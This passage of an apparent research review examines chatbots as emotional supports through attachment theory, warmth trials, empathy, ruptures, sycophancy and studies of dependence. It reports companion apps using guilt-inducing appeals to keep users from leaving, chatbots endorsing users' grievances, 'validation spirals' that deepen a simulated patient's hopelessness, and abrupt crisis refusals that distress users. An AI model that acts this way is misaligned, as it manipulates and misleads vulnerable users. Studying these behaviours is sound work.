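Every week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose during the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The effect was largest for moderately warm versions (λ around 0.5) and smaller for the warmest. The median model that companies released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28.

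At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as in a separate group who had talked to the model only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups. Overall, the warm versions of the model did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

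This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people sadder when their conversations end. It is weaker evidence of a bond, because nobody tested whether participants would mind switching to an equally warm replacement. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations mostly had no effect, although a partner who knows a person's history should be harder to replace.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether this kind of attachment harms people. After a month, emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health did not differ significantly. But this was a weak test because the treatment raised sadness at the end by only 6 points, so even a harmful attachment would hardly change the averages. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people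 who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The researchers report signs of "dependency formation" in the 23% of participants who became sadder about endings while liking the model less. That is below the 28% that would be expected if the two changes were unrelated, since sadness rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41% (.68 × .41 = .28). The warm versions did make the combination more common, with one extra case for every 23 people. However, a person can fit this pattern without finding it hard to stop using the chatbot or neglecting anything else.

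### When a chatbot refuses to continue

Users can also lose a chatbot's support in the middle of a conversation. When someone mentions suicide, general assistants may stop responding normally and give a crisis line number. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They compare the refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which can revive a client's old fears of rejection. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users express suicidal plans or intent. With 700 million weekly users in July 2025, that was about a million people a week, so even a rare bad reaction to refusals would affect many people.

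Ni and Yang present a framework and some users' accounts, including one person's post about a chatbot that seemed to offer complete empathy until a safety warning interrupted it. They propose that a chatbot acknowledge the user's distress, explain its limits and offer a choice of next steps before handing the user over to a crisis line.

Attachment theory adds to this proposal the prediction that abrupt refusals will most upset users who already rely on that chatbot when frightened. If these users react no worse than first-time users, the distress probably comes from receiving a cold answer at a bad moment. Kinder wording might help in either case.

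### Are companions unusually strong targets of attachment?

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", which provoke especially strong attachment because they combine features that other targets of attachment have only in part. A blanket is always available but does not respond, a celebrity has an inner life but does not know the fan, and a friend can respond with empathy but is sometimes busy or critical. In his comparison, an AI companion responds, seems to have feelings and to understand the user's, approves of the user, doesn't judge, and is available at any hour.

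He adds that companions engage a second system, caregiving, which motivates people to comfort someone who seems distressed. An audit of five major companion apps found that all of them used emotional appeals when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with people from the general population, these appeals kept users talking longer. On this account, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need her.

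De Freitas's own evidence casts doubt on the "hyper" part of the argument. Replika users felt closer to a family member than to their companion, and they expected to mourn a pet more than the companion. Companions ranked above other technologies, but that supports a more modest claim. A list of features also doesn't show that each one strengthens attachment. Constant approval might even weaken it, as extreme warmth did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

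The caregiving idea is more original, but it doesn't fit easily with the attachment idea. Bowlby thought people attach to someone stronger and wiser, and a companion that begs a user to stay is taking the weaker role. A user who loses it may then grieve as she would for a dog, for something in her care rather than for a source of safety. De Freitas says that researchers should measure the two separately. He predicts that people who feel guilty about leaving a companion will replace more of their human contact with it than people who seek as much comfort from it but feel less guilt. A study could show that guilt makes no difference. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also lists a tendency to make users protective as a trait that might harm them, and presents this as a hypothesis.

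Attachment does not require mutual care. A baby's attachment to his mother, for example, doesn't depend on his looking after her. Critics object that a chatbot feels nothing for the user, which is a good reason to deny that the two have a mutual relationship but does not rule out the user's attachment. *Human-AI attachment* describes researchers who keep the classic definition of attachment and treat one-way support as part of it, with AI providing the safe haven and the secure base.

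The objection is stronger against the claim that a companion chatbot is good for its user in the way a good parent is. A mother who cares about her son will sometimes send him to play with other children, even if he would rather stay with her. A company that earns money from long conversations has a reason to design a chatbot that keeps the user talking.

### Does attachment style predict how people use chatbots?

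People's attachment style is related to how they use a chatbot, whether or not they form a bond with it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, studied 168 frequent ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed the messages of 105 of them. Attachment anxiety correlated .40 with emotional engagement, which meant finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people, feeling relief afterwards, and feeling understood. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and frequency of use (beta = .43). Users with higher attachment anxiety also trusted ChatGPT's information more (beta = .27), while those with higher attachment avoidance trusted it less (beta = −.15).

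The study's results do not support the claim in its introduction that anxious users showed "increased dependence". The only question about dependence was whether people worried about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks, and neither attachment anxiety nor avoidance significantly predicted the answers. Someone could worry about this because she lets ChatGPT write her essays, even if she has never gone to it for comfort. Attachment anxiety was also unrelated to the number of messages people sent (r = .05).

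Anxious users used more emotional words (r = .31) and referred to themselves more often (r = .28) in their messages to ChatGPT. These results don't depend on what people said about their own use of it. One anxious user wrote, "Can you please love me?", but 74 of 100 sampled messages from the most anxious users asked for information or for help with homework and technical tasks. People who use emotional language with everyone would use it with ChatGPT too, so the pattern is better evidence about the user than about any tie to the program.

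Other surveys come closer to measuring harm. Heng and Zhang (2025) surveyed 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI, and measured problematic use with questions about addictive behaviour, such as trying to cut back and failing. Petrova (2025) describes the results in *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*. People higher in attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, partly because they also reported a stronger emotional attachment to the AI. Attachment anxiety strongly predicted problematic use among people inclined to see AI as human, but was not a significant predictor among the rest. This implies that the risk to people with attachment anxiety depends on the product, and that a less human-like chatbot might be safer for them.

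*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* examined whether companions that meet users' psychological needs also make them dependent. In an exploratory analysis, the indirect link between need satisfaction and dependence was .13 for people low in attachment anxiety and .22 for people high in it. The moderating effect was small (beta = .084). People high in attachment anxiety seem somewhat more likely to depend on a companion that satisfies them, but other factors explain most of the differences in dependence between users.

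Surveys at a single point in time cannot show whether insecurity or heavy chatbot use came first. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* warns that insecurity may precede heavy use, develop alongside it, or share a cause with it. For example, a man whose wife has just left him may feel insecure and also start talking to a chatbot. Neuroticism could also produce these correlations, as it could in psychotherapy, and Wang and colleagues did not control for it.

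The surveys also use "dependence" to mean different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reviewed research on problematic AI use and found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Only three measured it as attachment, and the other five borrowed their measures from addiction research. A person who scores high on an addiction scale may chat late at night out of habit, without caring which chatbot she uses.

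### Who benefited in the student trial?

In the Israeli trial of the therapy chatbot Kai, the chatbot lowered anxiety more than group therapy or a waiting list did. Researchers asked students about their attachment style, loneliness and social support before treatment. The report on these moderators covers 977 students, 18 fewer than the first report on the trial. The two reports probably share nearly all their participants, so they should count as one trial.

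The table below gives Kai's effect on anxiety compared with the waiting list, in points on a scale from 0 to 21. Negative numbers mean less anxiety.

| Characteristic before treatment | Effect when low | Effect when high | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −1.14 | −2.92 | < .001 |
| Attachment anxiety | −1.55 | −2.60 | .004 |
| Attachment avoidance | −1.99 | −2.41 | .04 |
| Social support | −2.65 | −2.11 | .02 |

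Students high in attachment anxiety therefore gained about one point more than students low in it. The difference for avoidance was less than half a point. Because the researchers randomly assigned students to Kai or the waiting list, this is better evidence than a survey. But Shoshani and colleagues tested four characteristics against five outcomes. Six of those 20 tests were significant, and about one would be by chance. If we divide the threshold by 20, to .0025, loneliness still significantly changes Kai's effect on anxiety and depression, but the result for attachment anxiety narrowly misses significance. Neither attachment dimension changed Kai's effect on depression, post-traumatic stress, well-being or life satisfaction.

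Group therapy also reduced anxiety more in lonely students, so their greater improvement was not limited to software. Attachment style made no significant difference to the results of group therapy.

Shoshani and colleagues think vulnerable students improved more because they used Kai more. The loneliest students wrote about 2,490 words a week, and the least lonely about 1,217. The report also gives their time with Kai as 124 and 61 minutes, but these figures are the word counts divided by 20, not a second measure of use. The evidence on attachment is less direct. The researchers combined anxiety, avoidance, loneliness and low support into one factor, which predicted the number of messages students sent (beta = .41). The number of messages in turn predicted a fall in anxiety (beta = −.44). The indirect effect is .41 × −.44, or −.18, most of the total effect of −.22.

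The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and advise caution about it. The paper describes the trial as preregistered, but the team registered it on 12 May 2025, a month after they began to collect data. A bigger problem is that the trial did not randomise how much students used Kai. A student who notices in the second week that the breathing exercises help will probably keep writing, and a student who gets nothing from them will probably stop. Use would then predict improvement even if writing more did no good. The moderator results don't have this weakness, because they compare students who were offered Kai with similar students who were not.

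### How benefit and harm can both be real

The surveys suggest that anxiously attached people are more at risk from chatbots, but the trial suggests that they benefit more. These findings would contradict each other only if they concerned the same product, outcome and period.

Kai offers exercises and prompts students to think about the people in their lives. Clinicians reviewed flagged messages and could contact a student in danger, and the researchers excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, psychotic or already in therapy. A commercial companion may have none of these safeguards and may urge users not to leave. The trial therefore gives no reason to expect that anxious people would benefit from such a companion. Nor do the surveys give much reason to think that Kai would harm them.

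The trial also measured symptoms and well-being over 12 weeks, with a follow-up three months later. It did not measure whether students found it hard to cut down on using Kai or saw less of their friends. Three-quarters of the students wanted to keep using Kai after the trial, which may mean they found it useful, some had come to depend on it, or both.

The same chatbot could both help and harm people in the same group. Suppose 100 anxiously attached students and 100 secure students use a chatbot for a year. Anxiety falls by an average of 2.6 points in the anxious group and 1.5 in the secure group, but ten of the anxious students become dependent on the chatbot, compared with three of the secure ones. Researchers who measured only average symptoms would conclude that anxious students should get the chatbot first, while those who measured only dependence would conclude that these students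 should avoid it. A clinician advising an anxious student would need both results, and would also want to know whether the ten who became dependent were among those whose anxiety had fallen.

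## What do empathy, genuineness and the repair of conflicts add?

Empathy, genuineness and the repair of conflicts concern how the therapist behaves, whereas attachment style is something the client brings to therapy. Clients tend to improve more with therapists who are empathic and genuine and who repair conflicts well. But clients who find a therapist empathic usually rate the alliance highly too, so most of these qualities add less to a prediction of improvement than their separate correlations suggest.

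### The record with human therapists

In 2019 a task force of the American Psychological Association published meta-analyses of many parts of the therapeutic relationship. Five of these meta-analyses cover Rogers's three attitudes, the real relationship and how therapists manage countertransference.

| Quality | Studies | People | Correlation with outcome | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
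| Empathy | 82 | 6,138 clients | .28 | 8% |
| Positive regard | 64 | 3,528 clients | about .14 | 2% |
| Genuineness | 21 | 1,192 clients | .23 | 5% |
| Real relationship | 17 | 1,502 clients | .37 | 14% |
| Managing countertransference | 9 | 392 therapists | .39 | 15% |

The original result for positive regard was a standardised difference of 0.28, equivalent to a correlation of about .14. Some summaries list the 0.28 as a correlation, which makes the effect look twice as large.

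The task force rated empathy and positive regard "demonstrably effective" and the other three "probably effective". Both ratings overstate the evidence, because these correlations may not be causal, for the same reasons as the correlation for the alliance.

The largest correlation in the table, .39 between managing countertransference and outcome, rests on the fewest studies. Managing countertransference means noticing personal feelings about a client and keeping them from steering the treatment. For example, a therapist who once nursed a sick parent realises that this is why she lets a frail client's sessions run over, and starts ending them on time. Reducing such reactions seems to explain little of the benefit. Good management correlated −.27 with countertransference reactions in 13 studies, and those reactions correlated −.16 with outcome in 14 studies. Multiplying the two gives a correlation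 of only about .04. Therapists who manage their feelings well are probably better at other things too, which may explain some of the difference.

### How much is left once the alliance is known?

*Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) combined 53 studies and found that the alliance correlated .50 with perceived empathy and .59 with perceived genuineness. According to the paper, the three concepts may not be distinct when the same person rates them all.

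The variance that two overlapping predictors explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Alliance and empathy each explain about 8% of the variance in outcome. If they were unrelated, they would explain 16% together. Because they correlate .50, they explain about 10%. Genuineness adds even less, raising the figure for the alliance alone from 7.7% to about 8.4%. These are rough estimates, since the correlations come from different sets of studies.

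The real relationship does better. Its correlation with the alliance has ranged from .48 to .66 in different samples, so the two together would explain 14% or 15% of the variance in outcome. That is a reason to keep studying the real relationship separately, though the evidence comes from only 17 studies.

Two analyses of patients' questionnaire answers suggest that the main division is between patients' views of the therapist and their views of the treatment. In a survey of 700 American psychotherapy patients, the goal and task items of the alliance scale grouped together, but the bond items grouped with a different questionnaire about positive feelings towards the therapist. An analysis of 332 patients' answers to several relationship scales found two groups of items, confidence in the therapist and confidence in the treatment. A chatbot user who gives high scores for empathy, warmth and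 bond may therefore be expressing the same favourable opinion each time.

### Empathy from a chatbot

Empathy is the easiest of Rogers's conditions to study with chatbots, because users can say whether they felt understood and observers can rate transcripts.

In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy summarise experiments in which AI-generated replies made people feel more heard and understood than replies from people without professional training. In another study, independent coders judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line staff, whether or not they knew which were which. But people who received a reply rated it as more attuned when they thought it came from a human rather than a machine.

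Yirmiya and Fonagy explain this by the effort that human attention takes. A therapist has limited time and energy, so careful listening shows that the client matters to her. A chatbot can recognise and name a feeling, but its reply does not show that anyone made an effort. This explanation is plausible and testable. If it is right, users who believe that a person spent ten minutes on a reply should benefit differently from users who don't, even when both groups rate the reply as equally empathic.

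Elliott et al. (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, studied remarks by human therapists that restate what the client has said or implied, such as "It sounds as if you felt alone in that house." The paper pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between such remarks and signs of success. Timing, delivery and adjustment to the client seemed to matter more. A language model can put a reflection into every reply, but these results make frequent empathic validation, such as Ash gives its users, weak evidence that a conversation helped.

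### What is left of genuineness?

A therapist who is bored but acts fascinated is being false. We could call a chatbot false in that sense only if we knew that its attitude differed from the one it expressed. Gelso's definition of genuineness is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it assumes someone who could intend to deceive.

Researchers can still study part of genuineness by checking whether what a chatbot says is true. A companion chatbot that tells a user it lay awake thinking about her has made a false statement, whether or not it has feelings. Researchers could count such statements, and could vary them in an experiment to see whether they lead users to expect things the product cannot do. Any intent to deceive belongs to the people who designed the product.

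Realism, the other half of the real relationship, applies more easily to chatbots because a user can be right or wrong about them. For example, she may or may not know that a chatbot is software, that the company can change it, and that it may lose track of what she said last month. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used general-purpose AI for emotional support at least weekly, using two-week diaries, interviews and chat transcripts. Participants' trust grew partly from a nuanced understanding of what AI is and from knowing that they controlled the conversation. But the personalised, positive and persuasive language of the replies seemed to discourage them from keeping in mind that they were talking to a machine. The sample of 24 volunteers is too small to establish how common this is.

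Questionnaires that measure the real relationship could give misleading results with chatbots. The short client version of the Real Relationship Inventory has four items on realism and four on genuineness, and a higher total means a stronger real relationship. A user convinced that her companion chatbot sincerely cares about her might give it top marks for genuineness because she is mistaken about what it is, and her total would rise as her perception became less accurate. Researchers would do better to report the realism and genuineness scores separately and to check the realism answers against facts about the product.

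Countertransference is even less useful for chatbots. A therapist who needs clients to like her may avoid telling them anything unwelcome, and supervision can help her see why. A chatbot's replies may also leave out unwelcome things because its developers trained it on users' approval. The developers can correct that by changing the training, without the self-examination a therapist does in supervision.

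### Ruptures and how researchers find them

The psychologists Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran divided ruptures in the alliance into two types. In a withdrawal rupture, the patient or therapist moves away from the other person or the work, for instance by falling silent, changing the subject or agreeing too readily. In a confrontation rupture, the patient or therapist moves against the other person or the work by complaining, blaming or trying to take control. The man who called his thought diary "damned silly stuff" was mildly confrontational. If he had said the diary was a good idea and then left it blank, he would have been withdrawing.

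*Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano and Muran, 2024) describes withdrawal and confrontation as opposite ways of handling a conflict of needs. A person who withdraws sacrifices what they want to keep the peace, while a person who confronts sacrifices closeness to insist on what they want.

Withdrawal is easy to miss. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* notes that patients may hide dissatisfaction to please the therapist, and that an anxious therapist may overlook the signs until the rupture has got worse. Researchers look for ruptures by asking client and therapist after each session about any tension or misunderstanding, by having trained observers code videotapes, or by checking for a sudden drop in alliance scores. Babl and colleagues point out that alliance scores miss many withdrawals, as well as ruptures that client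 and therapist resolve before the session ends.

Babl and colleagues combined four studies, with 301 clients in all, and found that more or worse ruptures went with poorer outcomes (r = −.21, or about 4% of the variance). The evidence is narrow, since 12 of the 18 correlations came from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, more ruptures in the third session went with less improvement in social functioning (r = −.32), but more ruptures in the fifteenth session went with more improvement (r = .30). With 44 people, chance can move a correlation by about .30 in either direction, so it may explain this reversal. Or a late rupture may sometimes be a sign of progress, for instance when a client who always gave in has begun to object.

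Chatbots would be convenient for this research because the software stores every word. Observers could code confrontations from the transcripts fairly easily. Withdrawals would be harder to identify, since a user who stops replying may be hurt or may have left for an unrelated reason. Asking users at the start of the next conversation whether anything last time was unhelpful would catch some withdrawals, but only among users who come back.

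### Does repairing a rupture help?

To repair a rupture, a therapist may explain a misunderstanding, change the task, or talk openly about what went wrong between them. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists some core steps: inviting the patient to discuss the problem, exploring and validating the patient's experience of it, and accepting at least part of the responsibility. With the man who found his diary silly, a therapist might say that she gave it to him without asking whether it made sense, and then help him find another way to record his thoughts that suits him better.

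In *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), Catherine Eubanks, Muran and Safran found that across 11 studies with 1,314 patients, those with repaired ruptures did better than those with unrepaired ones (r = .29, confidence interval .10 to .47).

Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the possibility that a repaired rupture does clients more good than a relationship with no ruptures. The figure of .29 cannot show this, because it compares clients whose ruptures were repaired with clients whose ruptures were not. It would look the same if every rupture did harm and repair undid only part of it. Clients who are easier to make peace with may also be easier to treat, which could contribute to the figure.

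Training therapists in repair is a better test, since researchers can decide which therapists receive it. So far, the effect on symptoms has been disappointing. Eubanks and colleagues found six studies, with 276 trainees, in which the trainees' patients did only slightly better than other therapists' patients (r = .11, confidence interval −.09 to .30). The difference was not statistically significant, although the interval includes a benefit as large as .30. Training seemed to work better when it was closer to cognitive behavioural therapy, when treatment was brief, and when fewer patients had personality disorders.

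Training changes how therapists and patients behave in sessions. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* describes a study in which therapists began the training after either the eighth or the sixteenth session of a 30-session course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Afterwards they blamed and directed their patients less and affirmed them more, and the patients spoke more openly. Gumz, Kästner and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach*, judge the evidence promising for reducing dropout and unclear for symptoms. They designed a randomised trial with 120 trainee therapists and 240 patients with depression, which is large enough to be much more informative than the earlier studies. Its main outcomes are depression and dropout after 20 weeks.

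A developer who teaches a chatbot to apologise and ask what went wrong therefore has no good reason to promise that users' symptoms will improve more. Fewer users might leave, which would matter because so many stop using these programs within weeks. An apology alone would hardly count as repair, though. If a user complains about breathing exercises and the chatbot apologises and offers another one, the disagreement about the task remains.

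### Do users miss out on useful disagreement?

Many critics think chatbots agree with their users too much and so deprive them of the disagreement that a good therapist provides. Volpato and colleagues cite a study in which Claude rarely challenged people who came for emotional support, except over safety. In an American Psychological Association survey in April 2026, 97% of psychologists agreed that chatbots might reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*). That is an opinion about what might happen, and 6% of invited psychologists completed the survey. When asked what they had seen in patients with ongoing chatbot relationships, 68% said the patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping.

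Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured the agreement itself. They gave the language model GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once told to reply as a close friend, and once told to reply as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. Soothing means comforting or reassuring the user. Reframing means offering another way to see the situation, or gently questioning the user's moral view of it. Endorsing means agreeing with the user about who or what is to blame, or making the emotion more intense.

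Suppose someone writes that her sister forgot her birthday because the sister has never cared about her. A soothing reply would say that this must hurt, a reframing reply would ask whether the sister has been under strain, and an endorsing reply would say that the sister is selfish.

| Change from the ordinary replies, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
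| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The model was more comforting in the role of a friend or a therapist than in its ordinary form, but it took the user's side more as a friend and less as a therapist. The role a company chooses for its chatbot therefore affects how much it disagrees with users, and companion chatbots are usually cast as friends. The differences are modest, but they show that a model can be warmer without agreeing more, so a developer can build a chatbot that both comforts and challenges users.

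Each of the reframing behaviours, including gentle pushback on the user's moral view, appeared in at least 68% of replies, while each of the endorsing behaviours appeared in 40% or fewer. The chatbots therefore did not always agree with users, which is some evidence against Cadena and colleagues' argument that current models only mirror their users' goals. But Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply to each post, and a model that questions a user at first may give way if she insists.

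Chi and colleagues found that lay people did not prefer more endorsing replies, a milder result than the common claim that people prefer chatbot replies that experts consider worse. They showed 94 American adults one post each with its three replies. The friend's replies scored 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness, practically the same as the therapist's 2.78. In 30 cases, two clinically trained raters both saw an endorsing behaviour in a reply, but most of the lay people who read the reply noticed it in only 18. Their helpfulness ratings therefore did not reveal endorsement, and a company that tunes its chatbot on such ratings could increase it without noticing.

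The two trained raters recorded whether a reply endorsed the user's view, not whether the endorsement was warranted. Someone whose employer has cheated him may need to hear that he is right. The raters also agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = .40), compared with .80 for soothing. The lay raters read replies to a stranger's troubles, and people may judge replies about their own troubles differently.

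The study did not follow anyone's mood or behaviour, so it cannot show that endorsement harms users. Research on human therapists doesn't show this either. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* reports that a therapist's challenge can have real consequences, but that its effect may depend on how the therapist introduces it. A blunt objection from a chatbot could drive a user away. It is reasonable to believe that agreement is harmful, but that belief would be wrong if users of a chatbot that often reframes what they say were no better off after some months than users of an equally warm chatbot that seldom does.

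### Ruptures with simulated patients

Single replies also don't show what may happen over a long conversation. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) had a language model play patients with different problems and attachment styles in conversations with three small open-source mental health chatbots. A search program tried different ways for the patient to continue, such as seeking validation or expressing resistance, and pursued the ones that led to trouble. Another model labelled the failures.

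The search found 67 paths to failure. Nineteen were "validation spirals", in which the chatbot kept affirming a patient's hopelessness and never offered another view or a way of coping. After a dozen turns the patient sounded more hopeless than at the start, although each reply would have seemed kind by itself. Only six were alliance ruptures, which Chandra and colleagues define as a build-up of dismissive remarks, changes of subject and similar slights.

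The search counted 19 spirals and six ruptures, but these counts don't show how common either is, because the search was looking for failures. It was also rewarded twice as much for finding a spiral as for finding a rupture, which steered it towards spirals. If the labelling model was as precise here as on test conversations, about five of the spirals and two of the ruptures would be false alarms.

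A simulated patient also cannot show how validation affects people. The researchers programmed theirs to become less distressed after an empathic reply and to lose trust after a dismissive one, so its loss of trust is an assumption of the simulation. Its growing despair may come from the fact that expressing more distress was one of its possible moves. The simulation does provide examples of conversations to look for in real transcripts. Three mental health practitioners read a sample without the labels, and all found the spirals concerning.

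### Epistemic trust

Agreement from a chatbot matters more if the user believes what it tells her. Epistemic trust is the willingness to treat what another person says as relevant and reliable. In Yirmiya and Fonagy's account, people are normally wary of new information about themselves, and those who have had bad experiences with others may be too wary to learn from anyone. When a client feels that the therapist has understood her story, she becomes less wary. She can then take in new ideas about herself and other people, try them out in daily life, and keep those that prove true. They describe the direct evidence for this, which comes from analyses of psychodynamic sessions, as preliminary.

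Yirmiya and Fonagy doubt that software can earn this kind of trust, because they think it depends on a source who has a mind and good intentions. But they also worry that a chatbot may bring about the feeling of being understood so easily that some users become credulous and take its replies as fact. These two claims pull in different directions unless one separates trust from well-placed trust. Researchers could do that by giving users a mixture of sound and unsound advice and calculating

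D = P(accept sound advice) − P(accept unsound advice).

A user who accepts 90% of a chatbot's sound advice and 80% of its unsound advice has a D, the difference between the two rates, of .10. A user who accepts 70% of the sound advice and 20% of the unsound advice has a D of .50. She trusts the chatbot less but is much better protected from unsound advice.

An existing questionnaire scores epistemic trust, mistrust and credulity separately. To be useful with chatbots, its scores would have to predict something like D, or how users fare later, better than simply asking users whether they trust the product. Yirmiya and Fonagy's paper is theoretical and gives no such scores for chatbot users, and Volpato and colleagues asked about trust in conversation rather than with this scale, so neither shows whether the scale predicts anything with a chatbot. The theory does make a testable prediction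 that, after a chatbot endorses their side of a quarrel, credulous users should become surer that the other person was to blame, and be slower to make up, than less credulous users who are equally fond of the chatbot.

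## What harms and dependence have studies of therapy and chatbots found?

Some people get worse during psychotherapy, and some come to depend on their therapists. Researchers have recorded both, but they have studied the benefits of therapy far more thoroughly. In chatbot trials, average effects on loneliness and social life have been small or undetectable, and nobody has established how often serious harm occurs.

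### How researchers record harm in psychotherapy

The simplest measure is the deterioration rate, the share of patients whose symptoms get clearly worse. Questionnaire scores move up and down by chance, so researchers often compare a patient's change with the change that measurement error could produce:

RCI = (x₂ − x₁) / (s√(2(1 − r))),

where x₁ and x₂ are the scores before and after treatment, s is the standard deviation and r is the reliability of the questionnaire. If higher scores mean worse symptoms, a patient has reliably deteriorated when this reliable change index is above 1.96. With s = 7 and r = .85, her score would have to rise by 8 points. Even among people whose condition stays the same, about 2.5% will cross that line by chance.

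*Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions*, a pilot trial with working adults, cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of people deteriorate after in-person psychotherapy. In the trial, between 1% and 9% deteriorated while the online programmes were running, depending on the group and the measure, and the rates were much the same in the control group. Because people lose jobs and fall ill whether or not they are in treatment, a deterioration rate is evidence of harm only if it is higher than the rate among similar people without the treatment.

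Other researchers ask patients directly, using questionnaires such as the Negative Effects Questionnaire or the Inventory of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP). The INEP also includes questions about whether therapy was to blame. In *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, 19% of former patients said they felt worse than before treatment, but 60% of those blamed only other circumstances, so about 8% of all patients felt worse and held the therapy at least partly responsible. These patients may be right, but they cannot observe how they would have felt without treatment.

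The questionnaires are not very good. *No pain, no gain revisited* reviews eight questionnaires and finds no agreement on which negative effects matter most, and inadequate evidence of reliability or validity for several of them. Asking only about bad experiences may also lead patients to expect them, so a newer questionnaire includes good experiences.

Rare harms are hard to study even in large samples. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, started with a representative sample of 5,562 people in Germany and found 244 who had been in psychotherapy within the past six years. A harm that affects one patient in a hundred would appear in two or three of those 244.

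### How often clients depend on therapists

*Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* covers hospital patients with chronic or treatment-resistant depression who received CBASP, a psychotherapy for chronic depression. On the INEP, 92.3% of them reported at least one negative effect.

| Negative effect | Patients reporting it |
|---|---|
| Dependence on the therapist | 45.2% |
| Stigma or money worries | 35.9% |
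| Worse symptoms or other changes in themselves | 33.0% |
| Worse relationship with partner | 17.2% |
| Worse relationships with family | 13.5% |
| Worse relationships with friends | 13.5% |
| Malpractice | 6.1% |

Dependence was the most common complaint, but it was usually mild. The average score was 0.21, or about 0.46 among the patients who reported any dependence, and nobody scored above 1.5. Scores for stigma and money worries went as high as 2.33. The average patient also reported that relationships with family and friends had improved, so many of these patients must have felt dependent on a therapist without losing touch with anyone else. The 45% rate of dependence is not a good estimate for ordinary outpatients, who are usually less ill and see their therapists less often.

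In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, a few clinicians described patients who had become dependent on a therapist or on therapy in general. These clinicians considered long treatments a particular risk. One wrote that some patients benefit from treatment but also become less independent. A study that measured only symptoms would count such patients as successes.

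A person is emotionally dependent on someone or on a chatbot when they rely on them for comfort, find it hard to rely on them less, and that reliance impairs other parts of their life. A patient who says she depends on her therapist may mean only that she would hate to stop now. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask whether she has tried to manage with fewer sessions and what she has given up to keep attending.

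### Does the relationship predict harm?

The correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome does not show that a poor alliance harms clients. If the average client improves by 0.8 standard deviations, a client whose alliance is one standard deviation below average would still be expected to improve by about 0.52 standard deviations (0.8 − 0.278).

*Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* describes the Vanderbilt Negative Indicators Scale, an early attempt to study harm. Raters listened to taped sessions and scored 42 possible problems, including a poor relationship between patient and therapist. Errors in technique, such as applying a method too rigidly, had the strongest link with outcome. But the two samples contained only 10 and 18 patients, and the raters did not agree consistently. With 18 patients, chance can shift a correlation by about .46 in either direction, so the result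 is weak evidence about either technique or the relationship.

The psychosis trial, in which sessions seemed to harm patients who had a very poor alliance with their therapist, is still the most direct evidence that a relationship construct predicts harm. There appears to be no comparable evidence that transference, attachment to the therapist or the real relationship predicts which clients will deteriorate or become dependent.

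### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use among 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 109 people each. The groups differed in whether they used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and in whether they were given personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical topics (such as budgeting) or no set topic.

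None of these assignments had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, regardless of their group. People who trusted it more or found it more socially attractive also reported more dependence and problematic use.

OpenAI's own report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes, while a few used it for far longer. The heaviest users socialised less by the end and became more dependent. The chatbot may have caused these changes, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might also have seen fewer friends and talked to ChatGPT more. Random assignment cannot rule out such explanations, because nobody was assigned to heavy use.

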